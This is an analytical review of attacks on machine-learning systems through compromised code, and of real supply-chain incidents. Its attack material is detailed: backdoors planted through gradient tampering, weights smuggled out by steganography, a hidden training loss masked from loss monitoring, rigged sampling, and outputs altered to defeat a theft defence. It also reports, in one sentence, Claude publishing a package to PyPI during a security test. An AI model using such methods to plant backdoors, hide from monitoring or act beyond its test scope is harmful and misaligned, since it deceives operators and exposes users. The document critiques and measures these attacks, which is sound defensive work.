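A thief who copies a model from the outside queries it and trains a new model on its answers. Inputs near the border between two labels are especially useful because they show where the border lies. One defence therefore calculates each query's margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, and rejects queries when several have unusually small margins.

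The probabilities come from a function called softmax, which converts a model's raw scores. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the probability of label i is

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.softmax*, the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The replacement in the MLSys paper first calls the original softmax. It then divides every probability by a constant k, and raises the probability of the top label until the total is 1 again. The table shows the effect with k = 4 on a picture that the model finds hard to classify:

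| Step | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| After dividing by 4 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| After raising the top label | 0.85 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.755 |

The service still returns "cat", but the margin has risen from 0.02 to 0.755, so a borderline query now looks like an easy one. In general, a margin m becomes 1 − (1 − m)/k. With k = 4, every margin is at least 0.75, so a defence that flags margins under 0.1 would no longer flag any query.

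The change leaves the predicted labels the same but alters the probabilities. Gao and colleagues give the labels as an example when they write that the change does not affect other outputs, but that claim is too broad. If the photo service displays its confidence, customers will see 85% where they used to see 40%. If it sends pictures below 60% to a human reviewer, the reviewer will stop receiving any, because the top probability can no longer fall below 75%. Operators who track confidence levels or the number of pictures sent for review could notice that something was wrong.

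A thief would prefer the true probabilities because they make a better copy of the model. They are easy to recover if the service returns the altered probabilities in full. Multiplying the two smaller values by 4 gives 0.38 and 0.22, and subtracting both from 1 leaves 0.40. Gao and colleagues mention that an attacker can design the function to allow this recovery.

As printed, the snippet would reveal the attack. It is meant to replace a softmax function in TorchVision's `transforms.functional` module, but softmax is in `torch.nn.functional`. Importing the package would therefore raise an `AttributeError`, which would usually stop the program unless the code were in a `try` block. Programmers commonly import both modules as `F`, which probably explains the mistake.

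Even if the code pointed at the right module, the replacement softmax would not work correctly. Most callers of PyTorch's softmax supply a `dim` setting, which specifies the array dimension to work along. The replacement accepts only the scores, so those calls would fail. It also finds a single highest value in the whole array, which is wrong for a batch of several pictures.

These are programming errors, and an attacker could fix them. A more serious difficulty is that other code may use the same function. Many language models and some image models are transformers, whose attention layers control how much each part of the input influences the others. Some implementations of these layers call `torch.nn.functional.softmax`. An overwrite that applied to those calls would distort the model's internal calculations and change its labels. PyTorch also offers softmax under other names, including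 `torch.softmax` and a method on tensors, and an overwrite of `torch.nn.functional.softmax` would not affect a defence that used one of those.

The idea therefore requires a defence that uses the function the attacker has replaced and a model that does not. It would have no effect on a defence that does not use margins and instead measures, for example, how similar a customer's queries are to one another.

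### Weights hidden in the model's outputs

An attacker who controls `forward` can try to send the model's weights out directly instead of copying the model from the outside. Gao and colleagues describe searching the stack frames and local variables for the weights. This search may be unnecessary in PyTorch, because `forward` is a method of the model and receives the model object, including its weights, each time it runs.

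The paper proposes hiding the model's weights in the service's normal replies, using steganography (concealing a message inside something that looks innocent). The backdoor's trigger can restrict the hidden data to replies that go to the attacker, so other customers get clean outputs.

A generated image has the most room for hidden data. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, between 0 and 255. Changing the lowest binary digit of a value alters it by at most 1, which nobody can see, so each value can carry one hidden bit. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can therefore hide 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 bits, or 24 KB, the figure Gao and colleagues give.

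A model with 100 million parameters (its individual weights), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 million bytes. At 24 KB per image, the attacker needs about 8,100 images, or slightly more, since the hidden data must also record which parameters it contains. At one image every ten seconds, this takes a little under a day. Other kinds of output have different capacities:

| Output | Hidden data in one reply | Replies needed for the 100-million-parameter model |
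|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 384 KB | about 510 |
| Colour image, 256 by 256 pixels | 24 KB | about 8,100 |
| Text, 4,000 characters of hexadecimal code | 2 KB | about 100,000 |
| One label out of 1,000 | just under 10 bits | about 160 million |

The text figure assumes that the attacker prints the weights, as the paper suggests for language models. No customer would see these replies, but anyone who read the service's logs would find pages of code. The method is hopeless for the photo service because it returns a single word. An attacker there would do better to disable the defence against theft and copy the model from the outside.

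The size of the model matters as much as the size of the output. Many language models have billions of parameters, and storing 7 billion of them at 16 bits each would take about 570,000 of the small images. But the attacker may not want all the parameters. Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and those may be the only secret part. Four million of them would fit in about 330 images.

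All these figures for images assume lossless delivery, meaning that the attacker receives exactly the pixel values that the overwritten code produced. PNG preserves these values, but JPEG compression discards fine detail and would destroy most of the hidden bits, as would resizing the image. An attacker can add redundancy so that some data survives, but each image then carries less. A service can protect itself against this method fairly easily by running JPEG compression in a separate process, where the compromised package cannot reach the compression code.

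The hidden bits could also be lost inside the program. Image generators usually calculate with fractional numbers, and later code rounds these to whole numbers between 0 and 255, which could erase bits that `forward` had hidden in the fractions. The attacker would probably also have to overwrite the code that produces the finished image, and know how that service does it. Gao and colleagues give no code for this attack, so there is nothing to test, but the arithmetic is sound and each step is possible in Python.

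### Conjunctive Poisoning, a related attack with measurements

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, reports the closest thing to an experiment on such attacks. The researchers altered what users of fifteen language and vision-language models received, without changing any weights. Their attacker puts malicious code in the wrapper around the model instead of overwriting another package's functions, then republishes the application and relies on other developers to copy it.

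The attack has two parts, which is why the researchers call it conjunctive. The wrapper contains a marker, a short piece of text that a reader is unlikely to notice. A settings file that comes with the wrapper contains two fingerprints, one of the marker, which the attacker calculates with a secret key, and one of the wrapper's own text. Each time the model produces an answer, the wrapper recalculates both fingerprints and compares them with those in the settings file. If both match, it changes the answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged.

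Splitting the condition makes it harder to review. Someone who reads the settings file sees only two long strings of digits and letters, which look like ordinary security data. The key also prevents other people from adapting the attack, because they need it to calculate a valid fingerprint.

The key is also the weak point in the scenario. It is not in the published files, so it has to come from the machine that runs the application, for instance from an environment variable. An attacker who has only published files has no obvious way to set a secret value on the victim's machine.

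The researchers used harmless changes, mainly a visible banner above the model's answer. They ran the same wrapper logic around open models on their own machines and around commercial models accessed over the internet, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing the two fingerprints gave the correct result every time, as expected with fixed values. The changed answer was visible in 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the failures to how programs format and process the answers. The extra code added less than 0.5% to the response time.

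Two other changes, adding a disclaimer and emphasising words, worked every time. Reordering a list of recommendations succeeded in about 17% of cases, and reordering sources in about 0.5%, because few of the answers contained a list or sources to reorder.

The banner barely changed the model's scores on ordinary performance tests. Accuracy at telling positive from negative film-review sentences went from 91.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on school science questions went from 79.9% to 79.3%. The researchers removed the banner before marking the answers, so these small differences are less informative than they seem. They do show that a test program which extracts only the answer can give a normal score while users see something else. For image captions, where the researchers compared the whole text, similarity to the clean output fell from 1.00 to 0.89 and returned to 1.00 when they removed the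 banner.

With various defences in place, the changed answer was still visible in 66 to 82% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret. One of the defences was a digital signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper or the settings file. Such a signature should not affect whether a banner appears, yet with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the success rate fell from 98% to 75%. The researchers mention formatting and filtering as general reasons for figures below 100%, but neither seems to explain such a large drop.

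The experiment supports part of the MLSys paper's argument. Code that runs after a model can change its answers in much the same way regardless of the model, and intact weights are no evidence that users receive the model's original output. The experiment doesn't test whether a dependency could make such a change by overwriting a function, or whether a service's operators would notice.

The remedies also differ. A publisher can sign the wrapper, settings file and weights, and an application that verifies all three before each use will reject an altered copy. The researchers also propose checking the wrapper while the application runs. Signing the application's own files would not stop a compromised dependency from overwriting `forward`.

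## What can compromised code do to training and sampling, and how well has it been measured?

Malicious code in the same process can interfere while training is still setting the weights, earlier than the attacks in the MLSys paper do. It can also tamper with sampling, the random draws a generative model makes when it produces a picture or a sentence. Researchers measured both kinds of attack in 2026. Only their attack on image generators clearly works by overwriting another package's function, and the others get similar access in other ways.

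Training repeats a short loop. The program takes a batch of examples, runs the model on them and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. Finally, code called the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

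new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Anyone who can alter the training examples, the loss or the gradients can alter what the model learns. Unlike an overwrite in memory, a change made during training stays in the weights after the malicious code is gone. If the publisher then signs the finished model, the signature also covers any backdoor added during training.

### Earlier attacks through training code

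In 2017, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that when a data owner trains a model with somebody else's code, that code can make the model memorise part of its training data, which an outsider can later recover from the model. In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put a backdoor attack in the code that calculates the loss. Their code creates poisoned examples during training and adds a second goal, learning the backdoor, to the loss. They called these backdoors "blind" because the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. Neither attack needs to overwrite anything, because the malicious code is already part of the training program. In 2024, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson attacked the random number generator behind randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and calculates how much tampering the answer can withstand. If the noise is less random than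 the defence assumes, that calculation can be wrong. Shumailov is also an author of the MLSys paper.

### Altering gradients before the optimizer uses them

*(A)iSpy*, published in July 2026, targets ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models and, in older versions, training them. ONNX Runtime accepts extensions so that chip makers can add their own code. One type of extension, a graph optimizer, rearranges a model's calculations to make them faster. (It is unrelated to the optimizer that updates the weights.) The training version exposes gradients as named outputs, so an extension can read and change them between the backward pass and the weight update. The malicious extension inspects every batch and acts when it finds what it was written to detect.

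Its main attack plants a backdoor with the help of an accomplice, who contributes a picture to a public dataset. The extension and the accomplice share a secret pattern of faint noise, called the carrier. The attack has four steps:

1. The accomplice adds a trigger to a picture, adds the carrier on top, and gives the picture the label that the attacker wants.
2. The extension compares each training picture x with the carrier c by calculating ⟨x, c⟩ / ‖c‖². The result is close to 0 for an ordinary picture and close to 0.05, the carrier's strength, for a marked one.
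3. The extension subtracts the carrier, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger instead.
4. It inserts the picture into the next 200 batches and multiplies the gradients of those batches by 5.

The researchers tested this with two known triggers, a white square and a slight warping of the picture. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures with 10 and 100 possible labels, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. The table shows how often a trigger produced the attacker's label after training with one poisoned picture:

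| Dataset | White square, without extension | White square, with extension | Warping, without extension | Warping, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's introduction claims over 97% on all three datasets, but its own results support that only for CIFAR-10.

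The single-picture result is also hard to reconcile with some of the paper's other figures. The researchers describe one picture as 0.02% of the training data, which their method amplifies a thousandfold to 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one picture is 0.002%, and the same amplification gives 2%. False alarms are a bigger difficulty. In a separate test, the extension found 92 to 96% of marked pictures, but the reported accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 1% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would flag and replay several hundred clean CIFAR-10 pictures along with the one marked picture. The paper does not explain how the single-picture runs avoided this.

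The researchers first ran these experiments in their own PyTorch training scripts. They then moved the attack into ONNX Runtime and got the same success rates as in matching PyTorch runs (97.1%, 94.8% and 92.8% on the three datasets). They distinguish their approach from the variable overwriting of Gao and colleagues on the grounds that an extension uses a documented interface. But their ONNX Runtime version also wraps the object through which the victim's program trains the model, and intercepts one of the runtime's internal functions. Both steps are closer to overwriting than this comparison suggests.

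### Leaking settings and spoiling models

The extension can also leak hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Good values take many trial runs to find, and companies often keep them secret. The researchers assume that each of five settings comes from a short list known to both sides, so all five fit into 14 bits.

If the victim publishes the weights, the extension hides each bit across 1,024 of them. It computes a total by adding some of these weights and subtracting the others according to a secret pattern, then adjusts the weights until the total is a multiple of a fixed step (for a 0) or halfway between two adjacent multiples (for a 1). If the victim only lets people query the model, the extension adds unusual questions and answers at the end of training. For example, the answer "willow" to a question about a notebook entry stands for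 a learning rate of 0.00001.

With both methods, the accomplice recovered every setting in all 19 combinations of model and dataset, which covered models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. Hiding the bits in the weights changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.0024. The message was only 14 bits long, so these results are weak evidence about whether the methods could leak something as large as a model's weights.

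The value of the stolen settings is less certain. The researchers compared them with settings drawn at random from the same lists, some of which made the model worse. On one dataset, the small model DistilGPT-2 had a perplexity of 102 before further training, 175 after training with random settings and 48 with the best ones. A competitor would probably start from published advice and do better than random settings.

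Some of the paper's other attacks need no accomplice. One adds random noise to the gradients near the end of training. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 1.4. A team could easily blame the loss on poor settings, although the smallest drops are hardly larger than the normal variation between runs. Another attack changes the labels of one group of pictures near the end of training. The model then gave 96 to 100% of that group the attacker's label, while accuracy on other pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

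The most destructive attack records which weights matter most during training, then reverses the sign of 25 of them. It cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image model, from 89.0% to 0.5%. Any routine test of the model would reveal this attack on availability.

The extension's broad view of training is specific to ONNX Runtime, since PyTorch gives its extensions no comparable view of the whole calculation. Code in a PyTorch process can reach gradients through hooks, functions that PyTorch calls when a gradient is ready, but it has to attach them to a particular model or its weights. The training version of ONNX Runtime is also discontinued. According to the release notes for Microsoft's *ONNX Runtime v1.20.0*, the version that the researchers attacked, 1.19.2, was the last for which Microsoft published the training packages. PyPI's download page, *onnxruntime training*, still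 lists it, so existing users remain exposed, but new projects have little reason to choose it.

### Making a model memorise secrets

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, revive the idea of malicious training code for language models. They found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, come with Python code that users must run to load the model. Their attacker publishes a model with malicious code and waits for a company to fine-tune it (train it further) on private text. The company's program calls the malicious code as part of the model, so the attack doesn't overwrite another package.

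During fine-tuning, the code looks for patterns typical of passwords and access keys, such as an equals sign close to the word "key". It assigns each secret an identifier and trains the model to output the secret in reply to a command containing that identifier. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker tries the identifiers in turn. Each reply includes a check code calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model made up.

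This extra training would normally raise the loss that the company sees. To hide the increase, the malicious code adds its own loss and subtracts a copy of the same number, so the total does not change. It marks the copy as a constant, which the backward pass ignores, so the gradient still includes the effect of the malicious loss. A company that watches only the loss would not see the addition directly, although the altered weights may affect later loss values.

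In the main setting, with Llama-3.2-3B, the attacker recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly. The attack works even if the company's computers are disconnected from the internet throughout training, because the attacker gets the secrets later from the model's ordinary replies. This experiment measured a leak through a model's outputs, which Gao and colleagues only described, but the amount of data is again small.

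### Replacing the random numbers

An overwrite can also take the chance out of a random choice. In this harmless example, a program should pick a cat half the time, a dog 30% of the time and a fox 20% of the time:

```python
import random

def pick():
    u = random.random()      # between 0 and 1
    if u < 0.5:
        return "cat"
    if u < 0.8:
        return "dog"
    return "fox"

random.random = lambda: 0.9
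print(pick())                # always fox
```

The overwrite leaves the probabilities in `pick` unchanged but fixes the number used to sample from them. It would not affect Python's own `random.choices`, which gets its numbers from an object inside the module rather than by looking up the name `random.random`.

You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, apply this kind of overwrite to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. A diffusion model starts with an array of random numbers, called noise, and turns it into a picture over many steps, guided by the user's prompt. With one common method, the starting noise is the only random ingredient:

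picture = f(noise, prompt)

The attack replaces the noise function with one that returns the same array every time. For settings that add fresh noise at each step, a second version supplies a random number generator that always starts from the same seed, so the entire noise sequence repeats.

The researchers ran ten prompts ten times each on three versions of Stable Diffusion. They compared the images using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. Under attack, the score was 1.00 in every trial. Without the attack, the average was about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest, SDXL.

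This confirms that the overwrite works, but any user can get the same result by fixing the seed, an ordinary option in such programs. The score appears to compare repeated runs of one prompt with each other, not with a picture the attacker chose in advance. To force a particular picture, the attacker has to know the prompt and find noise that produces that picture with that prompt. The paper does not explain how to find that noise.

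An attacker who doesn't know the prompt has much less control. Depending on how strongly the prompt guided the model, fixed noise gave scores of 0.222 to 0.279, compared with 0.066 to 0.109 for fresh noise. At the guidance strength used in the main experiment, fixed noise scored 0.222, not far above the 0.179 that the same model scored in that experiment without an attack. The abstract's statement that the attack "operates independently of the user's prompt" is therefore misleading.

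You et al. also report that 98 to 100% of unsafe pictures got past Stable Diffusion's safety filter. They give no figure for similar pictures without the attack, so it is unclear how much the overwrite contributed. The same results include cosine distances of 2.2 and 2.6 between prompts and pictures, although cosine distance as usually defined cannot exceed 2.

Users might well notice the attack, because people often repeat a prompt to get a different picture and the altered program would keep returning the same one.

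### Forcing a language model's next word

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program then draws one at random, much as `pick` does. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this draw as an extension of the work by Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson. The attack code reads the probabilities, finds the range of random numbers that would select the attacker's chosen token, and supplies a number in that range. The paper allows for either a malicious change inside a random number module or a hook that replaces it, so the attack does not necessarily overwrite another package.

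The attack produced exactly the intended tokens in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small older model. In the two failures, the intended token had a probability below one in ten million. The attack succeeded in all 180 trials on each of four larger models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. Safety training made no difference, because it changes the token probabilities but not the sampling step that draws from them.

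These rates mostly confirm the arithmetic. An attacker who can read the probabilities and control the draw could also choose the token directly, which is simpler. For example, Hugging Face's transformers package passes the probabilities to PyTorch's `torch.multinomial`, which draws a token in compiled code. The attacker could replace that function with one that returns the wanted token.

Some of the tests used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. No random number can select a discarded token, so the near-perfect scores suggest that the sampler had kept almost all the target tokens. An attacker who wanted the model to write arbitrary text would do worse. The researchers also say that the attack escapes perplexity monitoring, but a monitor that checked the probability of each chosen token could detect a run of very unlikely ones. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026)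 extends the attack to watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that help people recognise machine-written text.

The researchers who studied images and those who studied text both propose using a hardware card that generates unpredictable numbers from quantum measurements. For images, the program passes these numbers directly to the generator and never calls the overwritten function, and similarity returned to normal levels. For text, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the card and in none with it.

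The protection comes mainly from avoiding the overwritten function. Random numbers from the operating system would also vary from run to run, and *DiffusionHijack* lists them as a cheaper alternative. The text researchers reject a secure software generator because an attacker could replace the call to it. The same objection applies to their card, since the program reads the card's numbers through code in its own process, which a compromised package could also replace. Their security proofs cover the numbers the card produces, but not the code that reads them.

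### Could a dependency do the same by overwriting?

Once malicious code can change a gradient or a random number, its effect on the model does not depend on how it got access. How hard it is to get that access by overwriting functions depends on the attack. To add noise to gradients in PyTorch, a dependency could replace the optimizer's `step` method, which training programs call after the backward pass and which already has access to the weights and gradients. Amplifying a backdoor also requires the pictures and their labels, which `step` does not normally receive, so the attacker would have to overwrite at least one more function and make the replacements work together in a training program they may never have seen. The attack in *DiffusionHijack* needs to overwrite only one function, provided the victim's program looks that function up again at each call.

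None of the papers describes a test in which an ordinary dependency delivered such an overwrite to a program someone else had written. The researchers controlled both the attack and the target program, so their success rates leave out problems that a real attack could run into, such as an unexpected library version, a function that the program copied before the overwrite, or other code that breaks because it uses the overwritten function.

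## Has anyone been attacked this way?

There is no confirmed public case of a package changing what a model did by overwriting another package's variables or functions. Attackers have overwritten other packages' functions in thefts, mostly of cryptocurrency. They have also compromised popular machine-learning packages, usually to steal passwords or use the victims' computers.

### Six packages that stole Solana keys

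The closest Python case involves Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Anyone who knows a Solana wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend the money in it. Many Python programs handle these keys with a library called solders, whose `Keypair` class holds a private key and its matching public key.

Boychenko (2025), in *Monkey-Patched PyPI Packages Use Transitive Dependencies to Steal Solana Private Keys*, describes six packages that someone using the name cappership published on PyPI. Boychenko works for Socket, a company that scans packages for malicious code. Five of the packages (`solana-keypair`, `solana-publickey`, `solana-mev-agent-py`, `solana-trading-bot` and `soltrade`) looked like tools for Solana developers, with well-written instructions and links to genuine discussions on a programmers' forum. All five required the sixth, `semantic-types`, which contained the code that stole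 the keys. It worked as follows:

1. On import, the code saved several methods of the `Keypair` class under other names and put wrappers in their place. The methods included `from_seed`, `from_bytes` and `from_base58_string`.
2. When a program called one of these methods, the wrapper called the saved original and got a genuine keypair.
3. The wrapper started a background thread and returned the keypair, so the program carried on as usual.
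4. The thread encrypted the private key so that only the attacker could read it. It then sent the result as a memo, a short note attached to a transaction, on Solana's public test network, Devnet.

The attacker could collect the memos from Devnet's public records without running a server. The wrappers replaced methods on the `Keypair` class itself, so they also affected code that had already imported `Keypair` by name. Methods such as `from_bytes` rebuild a keypair from a saved key, so the malicious code could steal the keys of existing wallets as well as new ones.

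The attacker published harmless versions first:

| Date | Releases | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | `semantic-types` 0.1.2, `solana-trading-bot` 0.1.0 | None |
| 23 December 2024 | `semantic-types` 0.1.4, `solana-trading-bot` 0.1.1, `soltrade` 0.1.1 | None |
| 26 January 2025 | `semantic-types` 0.1.5, `solana-mev-agent-py` 0.1.0, `solana-keypair` 0.1.0 | Added in `semantic-types` 0.1.5 |
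| 28 January 2025 | `semantic-types` 0.1.6 | Same as in 0.1.5 |
| 4 February 2025 | `solana-keypair` 0.2.1, `solana-publickey` 0.2.1 | Loaded from `semantic-types` |

The five packages required `semantic-types` with a version specifier such as `>=0.1.2`, which accepts that version or any later one. A developer who read all the code of `solana-trading-bot` and `semantic-types` in December would have found nothing wrong. After 26 January, installing the same release of `solana-trading-bot` on a new machine also installed the malicious version of `semantic-types`. When Boychenko's article appeared four months later, on 29 May, all six packages were still on PyPI.

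The packages had more than 25,900 downloads in total, but the number of victims is probably much lower. Installing one of the five normally downloads `semantic-types` too, so one installation can count twice, and automated systems also download packages. Boychenko gives no figure for stolen keys or money. The memos would be a better measure, because the code signed them all with the same wallet and anyone could count them for as long as Devnet keeps its records.

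The theft began when a program imported `semantic-types`, directly or through one of the other five packages. Boychenko overstates the danger by saying that the malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed one of the packages, since pip does not import a package when installing it.

The case differs from the MLSys paper's scenario in two ways. First, the code had to open a connection to send out the keys. Boychenko considers this traffic indistinguishable from ordinary wallet activity, which may be true for a developer testing on Devnet. But a program that trades real money normally uses Solana's main network, so a connection to Devnet would be unusual. Second, the attacker owned all six packages and had to persuade people to install one of them, whereas Gao and colleagues assume a malicious contribution to a package the victim already uses.

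### Two similar thefts in Python

An attacker had targeted the same `Keypair` class in 2024. The real Python project for Solana is called `solana-py` on GitHub but `solana` on PyPI, so the attacker was able to take the name `solana-py` on PyPI. Sonatype's *Ideal Typosquat 'solana-py' Steals Your Crypto Wallet Keys* explains why developers could easily install the wrong package. The documentation for solders called the project `solana-py`, the fake included code from the real package, and its version number, 0.34.5, was slightly higher than the real one's 0.34.3.

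The fake package replaced `Keypair.__init__`, the method Python runs to set up a new `Keypair` object. The replacement tried to send the key's bytes to a page on Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small AI applications. Sonatype, a software security company, points out that the attack could harm users of the developer's application as well as the developer.

The third package, `set-utils`, also replaced functions. It was advertised as a set of simple tools for working with Python's sets, and appeared on PyPI on 29 January 2025. Socket's *New PyPI Malware ‘set-utils’ Exfiltrates Ethereum Private Keys Through Blockchain Transactions* (2025) reports that it wrapped `from_key` and `from_mnemonic`, two functions that Python programs use to open accounts on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network. The wrappers returned a working account and sent out its encrypted private key in a transaction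 on a test network. The package had about 1,000 downloads by early March, when Socket reported it and PyPI removed it.

The published code of `set-utils` closely resembles that of `semantic-types`. Both use the function names `augment_func` and `transmit`, both start a background thread for each key, and the malicious version of `semantic-types` came out three days before `set-utils`. The two packages may have the same author, or one may be a copy of the other, though neither of Socket's articles connects them.

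### Earlier and larger cases in JavaScript

JavaScript also lets one package change objects that another has defined, and attackers used this years before the MLSys paper. In 2018, a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help maintain `event-stream`, a package with about two million downloads a week, and its owner accepted. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what followed. On 9 September, right9ctrl made `event-stream` depend on a little-known package called `flatmap-stream`. On 5 October, a new version of `flatmap-stream` containing malicious code appeared. Every project that used `event-stream` and accepted its updates could then receive the code through a transitive dependency.

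The target was Copay, an application for storing Bitcoin. The malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the short description of the project using it. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the description that worked was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". In any other project, decryption failed and nothing happened.

When Copay's developers built a release, the malicious code added its final stage to a file in a barcode library that Copay also used. It reset the file's modification time and restored the original contents when the build ended. The finished application contained the altered file, but the developers' own copy looked untouched.

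On a customer's phone, that final stage overwrote the function `getKeys` in memory. This function, part of another package, supplies a wallet's private keys. The new version returned the correct keys, but also sent a copy to the attacker if the account held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack succeeded against several users.

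This case is closer to the MLSys threat model than `semantic-types` is. The victim relied on a legitimate package, the malicious code was in one of its dependencies, and the attacker knew the target program's internal functions well enough to replace the right one. The overwrite took about a dozen lines, and most of the effort went into getting it into Copay unnoticed.

The largest case came in September 2025, when an attacker tricked the JavaScript developer Josh Junon into giving away a password and a one-time login code. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages, including `chalk`, which colours text, and `debug`, which prints messages for developers. Eriksen's *We Got Lucky* puts the packages' combined downloads at about 2.6 billion a week and cites an estimate of 2.6 million downloads for the malicious versions.

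The code took effect only in web browsers. According to Upwind, a cloud security company, it replaced `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, the browser's standard ways of requesting data, and intercepted calls to cryptocurrency wallets. The replacements searched servers' replies for cryptocurrency addresses, and the code redirected payments to the attacker.

This attack changed the data itself, whereas the thefts described above copied a secret and left the program's results alone. The attacker altered a server's reply before the web page received it, much as Gao and colleagues propose to alter a model's answer before the customer receives it, by overwriting `forward`. If an affected website displayed a chatbot's answers, they could have passed through the same replaced functions, although the code targeted only cryptocurrency.

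### Compromised machine-learning packages

Attackers have also seriously compromised machine-learning packages, but for other purposes. The malicious `torchtriton` package reached people who installed PyTorch's nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The nightly version is an experimental build that changes daily. PyTorch says its own download site offered a package of the same name, but pip gave priority to the malicious one on PyPI. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch.

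The package also stole SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It sent the stolen data out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. The malicious code ran only if the user's program imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default.

Ultralytics is a popular library for recognising objects in pictures. On 4 December 2024, attackers published a malicious version, 8.3.41, which downloaded a program that used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. According to a summary quoted in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024), the attackers exploited a known weakness in the automated system that built the project's releases, so they didn't need to get a malicious change past a human reviewer.

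The most recent of these cases involved PyTorch Lightning, a package that runs the training loop for its users. On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, thirteen minutes apart. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that importing either version started a background process that ran 11 MB of disguised JavaScript. This code collected passwords and access keys for GitHub and for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. It also used the stolen keys to publish infected versions of the victims' packages.

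The maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), confirms both version numbers and describes the code as credential-harvesting. Sonatype attributes the incident to a compromised publisher account, but the advisory, last updated on 12 May, says the maintainers were still investigating the cause. PyTorch Lightning has about 11 million downloads a month, but Microsoft found the malicious code on only "a small number of devices", according to Daily Security Review's *11 Million Downloads, One Poisoned Version*.

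None of the published accounts of these three incidents describes any change to a model. The PyTorch Lightning case is the most telling, because the attackers took passwords even though they were well placed to alter gradients or weights. That package calls the backward pass and the optimizer for the user.

AI systems can also publish malicious packages. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude uploaded one called `mlflow-ui` to PyPI during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. By Anthropic's count, the package was available for about an hour and had 15 downloads.

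### The sabotage case at ByteDance

The best-known dispute over sabotaged training code involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024, it dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern on one of its research teams. In an internal notice that November, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack the team's training runs in June and July, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its computers. ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

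The court awarded much less, ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all wages from the internship, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The case is civil, and no court has convicted Tian of a crime over it.

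Tian admits part of the conduct. In an October 2026 podcast, Tian described using GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's work. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes Tian as saying that this happened about five times over roughly ten days and was not "poisoning". Tian says the aim was to stop that intern from taking computing time from others, and denies touching anyone else's experiments.

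Former colleagues tell a very different story, which they published on the day the podcast appeared. Five of them gave their names. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their allegations, which cover two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku, from March to the end of July 2024. They allege that Tian:

- added noise to the weights of a model that prepared text for LlamaGen;
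- changed the optimizer so that it moved the weights in the direction that increased the loss;
- doubled the size of each training step while the logs went on showing the normal value;
- made the order of the training data depend on the current time, so that nobody could repeat a failed run exactly;
- made a machine occasionally skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole run.

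The colleagues say they found files for these changes in Tian's personal folder. The allegations come from one side, and Tian had not responded to the technical details by mid-October. The ruling came before the colleagues published their account, and its finding of breach of contract does not confirm their allegations.

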